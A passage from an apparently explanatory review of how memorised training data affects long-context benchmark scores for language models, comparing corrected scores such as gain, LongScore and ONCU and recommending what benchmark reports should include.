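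Gemini did slightly worse with such passages, scoring 63.3% against 68.7% without them. On 100 items, that difference could be chance, but the results for individual books imply a fall across all 795 items too, from about 65.5% to 62.0%. Always answering "consistent" would score 54.6%. Yu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may rely on memory and ignore the text. Alternatively, the search may have missed the passages that mattered, since the books average 408,000 tokens and the models saw about a twentieth of that. Testing the models with the full books would help to decide between these explanations. *PRELUDE* provides good evidence that models reason poorly about novels, but its results don't show that models need the novel in the prompt.

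### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Protection against recall | Realism | Cost | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Good for the models used as filters, uncertain for others | High if the documents are real, but the mix of questions shifts | A few model calls per question, plus the questions lost | Until models learn more about the documents |
| New texts | Strong for models trained before publication | High | Readers for every new batch, and copyright limits | Perhaps a year or two |
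| Invented texts | Strongest, if the text doesn't mirror a real one | Lowest | Cheap to generate, expensive to check | Long, if the builder keeps the texts private or generates new ones |
| New questions on known texts | Blocks remembered answers, but not memory of the book | High for the text, unusual for the task | About ten minutes of an expert's time per item | Shrinks as models learn the books better |

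The estimate of a year or two for new texts is rough and based on how often developers release models with later training cut-offs. Models may be able to answer questions about a new novel from memory sooner than that if reviews and summaries are published before their training cut-off.

Invented texts are the safest choice for measuring whether a model can read, provided that people can answer the questions from the text. Recent texts are better for estimating how well a model will handle a real contract or novel, but every model tested should also be run without the document. Builders can also combine approaches. SeedRG and *RECON* both filter invented material, and *PRELUDE*'s backstory questions would protect far better against recall if they were about novels as recent as NoCha's.

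## What does a long-context score show once memory is taken into account?

Most long-context benchmarks still use documents that models may have seen in training. Researchers have proposed ways to correct the scores without replacing the documents. Of the three corrected scores below, LongBench's gain and Xia's ONCU correct for memory, while LongScore corrects for a different factor.

### Three corrected scores

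The simplest is the subtraction that Bai and colleagues suggested for LongBench:

gain = full-document score − no-document score

GPT-3.5 scored higher than ChatGLM2-6B on HotpotQA but gained less from having the document, and the same was true on LongBench's other two English Wikipedia datasets. Averaged over the eight datasets compared, GPT-3.5 led by 4.5 points on the full-document score and by 2.2 points on the gain.

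Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, use a different baseline. They take a model's average score on documents of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and call it base ability. At any greater length,

LongScore = (score at that length − base ability) / base ability

LongScore is the percentage change in a model's score from short documents to long ones. A model that scores 50 on short documents and 40 on long ones has a LongScore of −20%. This does not remove the effect of memory, and memory can even raise it. Suppose two models can each find 80% of the answers by reading short documents and 40% by reading long ones. The first has no useful memory, so its LongScore is −50%. The second can recall half the answers it fails to find, so it scores 90% and 70%, and its LongScore is −22%.

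Yang and colleagues handle memory separately, by dropping questions that a model answers well enough with no document. Their ranking of four models still changed a great deal under LongScore. Llama 3.1 8B went from third to first, although its average on documents of 8,000 tokens or more was 36.3, below Qwen2.5 14B's 40.7. Llama 3.2 1B went from last to second with an average of 20.4. LongScore is a reasonable way to judge how well a developer has extended a model's context window, but raw scores at the relevant length are a better guide for anyone who just wants long documents read well.

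Xia's ratio is called ONCU, for oracle-reference normalized context utilization. It needs an evidence-only score as well:

ONCU = (full-document − no-document) / (evidence-only − no-document)

The denominator is the gain from the evidence alone, and ONCU is the share of that gain that remains when the model gets the whole document instead. Suppose the two systems that score 0.60 with the document both score 0.80 with the evidence alone. ONCU is then 0.50/0.70, or 0.71, for the system that scores 0.10 with neither, and 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, for the system that scores 0.50 with neither.

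If the evidence-only score equals the no-document score, the formula divides by zero. If the evidence-only score is lower, a model that scores higher with the full document than with no document gets a negative ratio, which makes no sense. Xia treats ONCU as invalid in both cases. Either case can arise because the model can already answer most of the questions without the document, or because the selected passages leave out a sentence it needs.

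A small positive denominator also makes ONCU overly sensitive to small changes in the scores. On 100 questions, a model that scores 0.70 without any text, 0.75 with the evidence and 0.73 with the document has an ONCU of 0.60. One more correct answer with the document would raise its ONCU to 0.80.

### What the ONCU study found

Xia tested five open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on 200 synthetic problems, 200 HotpotQA questions and 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. Each model answered every question under all four of the protocol's conditions, giving 18,000 answers in total. A keyword search supplied the retrieved passages.

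On the synthetic problems, the models could answer almost nothing from memory, and they scored at least 0.90 (F1) when given only the evidence. With the full document they scored 0.51 to 0.73, and ONCU was between 0.52 and 0.76. They did much better with retrieved passages, where ONCU was 0.84 to nearly 1.

The Wikipedia questions gave the opposite result. On HotpotQA, ONCU was 0.72 to 0.91 with the full document and 0.54 to 0.64 with retrieved passages, apparently because the search often missed part of the evidence. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the corresponding ranges were 0.37 to 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.38. Better search methods narrowed the gap. Xia concludes that neither full documents nor retrieval is better in general.

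Truncated input may explain the synthetic results more simply than poor reading does. In a larger synthetic test, Qwen3-14B's ONCU was 0.980 on documents of 4,000 tokens, 0.618 at 8,000, 0.300 at 16,000 and 0.150 at 32,000. A model that read perfectly but received only the last 4,800 tokens would score 1.00, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15.

The position of the evidence is also consistent with the software cutting off the start of the documents. In the longest documents, Qwen3-14B recovered none of the evidence in the first eight tenths of the text, about half in the ninth tenth and all of it in the last. That is equivalent to using only the last 4,800 of 32,000 tokens. Xia attributes the pattern to models making poor use of evidence early in a long text, and reports setting the context window to 32,768 tokens. But the match is so close that the software may have been cutting the documents anyway. ONCU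 cannot show whether a model overlooked the text or never received it.

ONCU also leaves out some of the questions where prior knowledge matters most. Xia sorts the questions into groups, calculates the ratio for each group and averages the valid ratios. On HotpotQA, 9 or 10 of the 38 groups were invalid for each of the three main models, and all the invalid groups contained comparison questions. The models scored about 0.70 to 0.78 on these questions with no document. It probably helped that a comparison question usually names both candidate answers.

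### How a correction changes a ranking

On LongBench v2, GPT-4o scores 50.1% when given the documents and GLM-4-Plus scores 44.3%, a lead of 5.8 points. Having the documents raises GPT-4o's score by 17.0 points and GLM-4-Plus's by 16.7, so the lead almost disappears when the models are compared by gain. The remaining 0.3 points amount to one or two of the 503 questions.

These results don't show that the two models read equally well. GPT-4o gained more on four of the six kinds of task. GLM-4-Plus gained more only on dialogue histories and structured data, where its no-document scores were far below chance, probably because it often declined to answer. Declining to answer without the document lowers the no-document score and so increases the gain. If GLM-4-Plus had guessed at all 72 questions in those two categories, its overall no-document score would have been about 30% and its gain about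 14 points.

Xia's results for 2WikiMultihopQA show how much the method of averaging matters. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the ONCU formula directly to each model's three overall scores.

| Model | No document | Full document | Evidence only | Published ONCU | ONCU from overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.278 | 0.625 | 0.799 | 0.596 | 0.67 |
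| Qwen3-14B | 0.274 | 0.560 | 0.735 | 0.534 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.186 | 0.549 | 0.774 | 0.610 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.314 | 0.537 | 0.783 | 0.369 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.282 | 0.472 | 0.725 | 0.371 | 0.43 |

In the published figures, Qwen2.5-14B moves from third place to first. In the overall scores, it ties with Qwen3-14B, and the rest of the order matches the full-document ranking. The published average gives small and large groups of questions equal weight, so the change at the top comes mainly from the grouping rather than from memory.

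On HotpotQA, Mistral Small beats Qwen2.5-14B with no document (0.352 to 0.241), with the full document (0.744 to 0.733) and with the evidence alone (0.830 to 0.767). But its ONCU is lower, at 0.81 against 0.91, because a model that does very well with isolated evidence has further to fall when given the full document. Xia describes ONCU as a diagnostic to use within one model and one task. That seems right, since a developer can use it to tell whether a model has trouble searching the document, but it is a poor basis for ranking models.

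### Why subtraction can over-correct

A model may know an answer and also read it in the document. Subtraction then takes away credit for something the model really did read. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and can find a share r in the document, and that knowing an answer makes it neither easier nor harder to find. The model is right if it does either, so

full-document score = r + k − rk

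gain = r(1 − k)

If two models can each use the document to find 60% of the answers they don't already know, they read equally well. A model that already knows 10% of the answers scores 64% with the document, a gain of 54 points. One that already knows 50% scores 80%, a gain of 30 points. Subtracting the score without the document therefore makes the second model look little more than half as good at reading as the first.

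Dividing the gain by 1 − k gives 0.60 for both. ONCU has a similar advantage. If the model can find a share e of the answers in the isolated evidence, k cancels and the ratio is r/e. This is a good reason to use a ratio instead of a difference, but it assumes that whether a model knows an answer is unrelated to whether it can find it. The facts a model knows are often ones that the document states prominently. In that case, the remaining questions are harder than average, and the ratio will understate how well the model reads the document as a whole.

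Subtraction can also correct too little, when a model recalls an answer only after seeing the text. *LCM* (2026), a study of how software agents manage long inputs, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the data in OOLONG, a benchmark that requires a model to combine information from many items, and gave the right answer without working it out from the text. Accounting for this narrowed the gap between the study's two agents but did not change which one scored higher.

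### Is using memory a fault?

If a hospital lowers the recommended dose of a drug in its guidelines, a model that learned the old dose in training must give the new one when asked what the guidelines recommend. Similarly, if a contract has an unusual notice period, the model must give that period rather than the usual one. Shaier and colleagues argue more generally that relevant text should always take priority over memory because the world keeps changing, and that in fields like medicine, adapting to the text may matter more than knowing a lot.

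But they also want the ideal model to know as much as possible, for good reasons. A contract may use the term "force majeure" without explaining it, so a reader needs to know what it means already. Some tasks, such as the hybrid needle test, require both memory and the text. Background knowledge also helps a reader notice a misprint. In Shaier and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the models, when given the passage, did better on questions they could already answer without it. On science questions, BigBird got 99.1% of those right and 96.6% of the others, though the questions it already knew may have been easier.

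Researchers disagree mainly about what a model should do when the text doesn't contain the answer. Shaier and colleagues hold that a model that knows the answer should still give it when the passage is irrelevant. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) would count that answer as wrong. Its benchmark asks the same question with sufficient and with insufficient text, and the model should abstain when the text is insufficient. Models answered too often, which the study links closely to knowledge from training leaking into their answers.

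Whether a model should use outside knowledge depends largely on what the user wants to know. If the user asks "What notice period does this contract require?" and the contract doesn't specify one, supplying the usual 30 days is a serious error, because the question is only about the contract. "How much notice do I have to give?" is about the user's situation, and the law may set a notice period when the contract doesn't. In that case, a helpful model would use outside knowledge and tell the user it had done so.

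Following the text is also risky because the text may be wrong. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) separates faithfulness to a supplied text from correctness about the world. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) uses one question to illustrate the risks of relying on memory and of relying on the text. When asked who the US president is, with no text supplied, Qwen2.5-7B answers Joe Biden, which was correct when it was trained but is now out of date. A current news page could correct that answer, but a model that follows any page it receives will also repeat false claims from an inaccurate one.

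A tendency to follow the text can reflect a weakness in the model. Shaier and colleagues found that models that coped badly with distracting words were often better at adopting altered facts from the passage. Adding distractors to the passage cut DistilBERT's accuracy on science questions it could already answer from 97.4% to 4.0%, yet it was among the better models at adopting altered answers. The researchers suggest that such models attend to everything in the passage, relevant or not.

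Newer models may override the text less often than the older experiments imply. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had models write sentences from small sets of facts, some true and some false. Faithfulness to false facts was only 0.05 points lower than to true ones on a five-point scale. The researchers also found that a badly chosen grading model would have exaggerated the effect. The inputs were short, so the finding may not carry over to long documents.

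Memory is a source of error in a test of reading, whichever side is right about how models should behave. A person who passes a reading exam because they already knew the book has done nothing wrong, but their mark is weak evidence of how they would do with another book.

### Comparing models and claiming progress

The formula for the full-document score can be used to estimate how much memory can distort a comparison. If two models can both find a share r of the answers in the document, but one already knows the answers to 5 percentage points more of the questions, that model will score 5 × (1 − r) points higher. The gap is 1.5 points if r is 0.7 and 3.5 points if r is 0.3, so differences in memory matter most on hard benchmarks.

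Published leads are often smaller than that. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 46 models on 1,500 tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 73.42 and GPT-5 scoring 72.61. The documents come from the public internet, and the main results table doesn't include scores for models tested without them, so it can't show whether the 0.81-point lead reflects better reading.

A newer model's higher score doesn't by itself show that the model uses long texts better either, because it may have both better long-context training and more knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of AI search agents, argues that a model can already know the facts a benchmark asks for even if the benchmark itself never leaked into its training data.

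Leaked tests can still change scores and rankings substantially. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models no credit for test items that had apparently leaked to them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and from first place to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The tests mostly covered coding, mathematics and general knowledge, with no long documents.

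Like subtraction, this correction goes too far because a model that has seen a problem before may also be able to solve it without relying on memory. The correction lowered ERNIE's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 100 to 3.66, but the corrected score is a lower limit on ability.

Some benchmark scores need hardly any correction for memory. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), GPT-5.1 solved under 1% of the tasks in CL-Bench without the supplied texts. Experts had written or altered much of this material, for example by inventing a legal system for a fictional country, and each text took them about 20 hours. By the formula above, memory could add less than one point to GPT-5.1's score. A later model would need its own run without the documents.

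### Choosing a model for private or recent documents

The part of a model's benchmark score that comes from memory won't carry over to documents it can't have memorised, such as last week's board minutes. The LongBench v2 figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. The estimate assumes that a model either knows an answer or doesn't, and that it finds some of the answers it doesn't know in the text and guesses the rest. On equally hard but unfamiliar documents, GPT-4o would score about 44% instead of 50.1%, and GLM-4-Plus about 42% instead of 44.3%. GPT-4o's lead would shrink from 5.8 points to 1.8, or by less if GLM-4-Plus knew more answers than its score without the documents suggests.

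Even this estimate may be too high, because a model can make better use of a text when it is already familiar with the content. *NanoKnow* found that small models with a passage in the prompt were consistently more accurate on questions whose answers also appeared in their training data, though those questions may have been easier in other ways. Most answers in private documents will not have appeared in the training data, so models may be less accurate on them.

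The best evidence comes from testing a model on the user's own documents. A few dozen questions can expose a serious weakness, though they won't show which of two good models is better. Some questions should have no answer in the document, to catch a model that fills gaps from memory. Others should cover terms that differ from common practice. A private contract is often a standard form with a few changes, and a model that remembers the standard form is most likely to get those changes wrong.

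Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also matters if the model must admit when it is unsure. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, the models trained on anonymised text were better calibrated when answering from a passage, with an average calibration error of 0.091 compared with 0.128 for ordinary models. These were small research models, so the result is more a reason to measure calibration than a guide to which model to buy.

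### What a benchmark report should include

No single corrected number can replace the raw scores, because each correction hides something a reader may need. The no-document run also takes very little compute, since most of the compute goes to processing the long text it leaves out. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* sets a good example by reporting accuracy with the claim alone, with the claim and its evidence, and with the evidence inside longer text. Adding the evidence raised accuracy by up to 0.20 on one dataset and only modestly on another.

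A report on a long-context benchmark should give:

- **The full-document, no-document and evidence-only scores** for every model on the same questions, with the chance level and margins of error. If the benchmark mixes novels, code and company filings, it should give them for each type.
- **How individual answers changed.** A gain of 17 points could mean that the document fixed 17 answers in every 100, or that it fixed 27 and spoiled 10. The report should count the questions a model got right both times, only with the document, only without it, and neither time.
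- **The prompts and settings**, including whether the model could decline, how often it did, and whether reasoning was on in every run.
- **How much of each document reached the model**, measured from the input the software actually passed on and not from the advertised window.
- **Dates.** Readers need to know when the documents and questions became public, when each model's training data ends, and when the no-document test took place.

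Anyone who claims that a model copes well with length should also report its score on short documents. If they claim that it follows the text over its memory, they should report its results on questions the text cannot answer and on altered documents, including how often it gave the original fact instead of the altered one.
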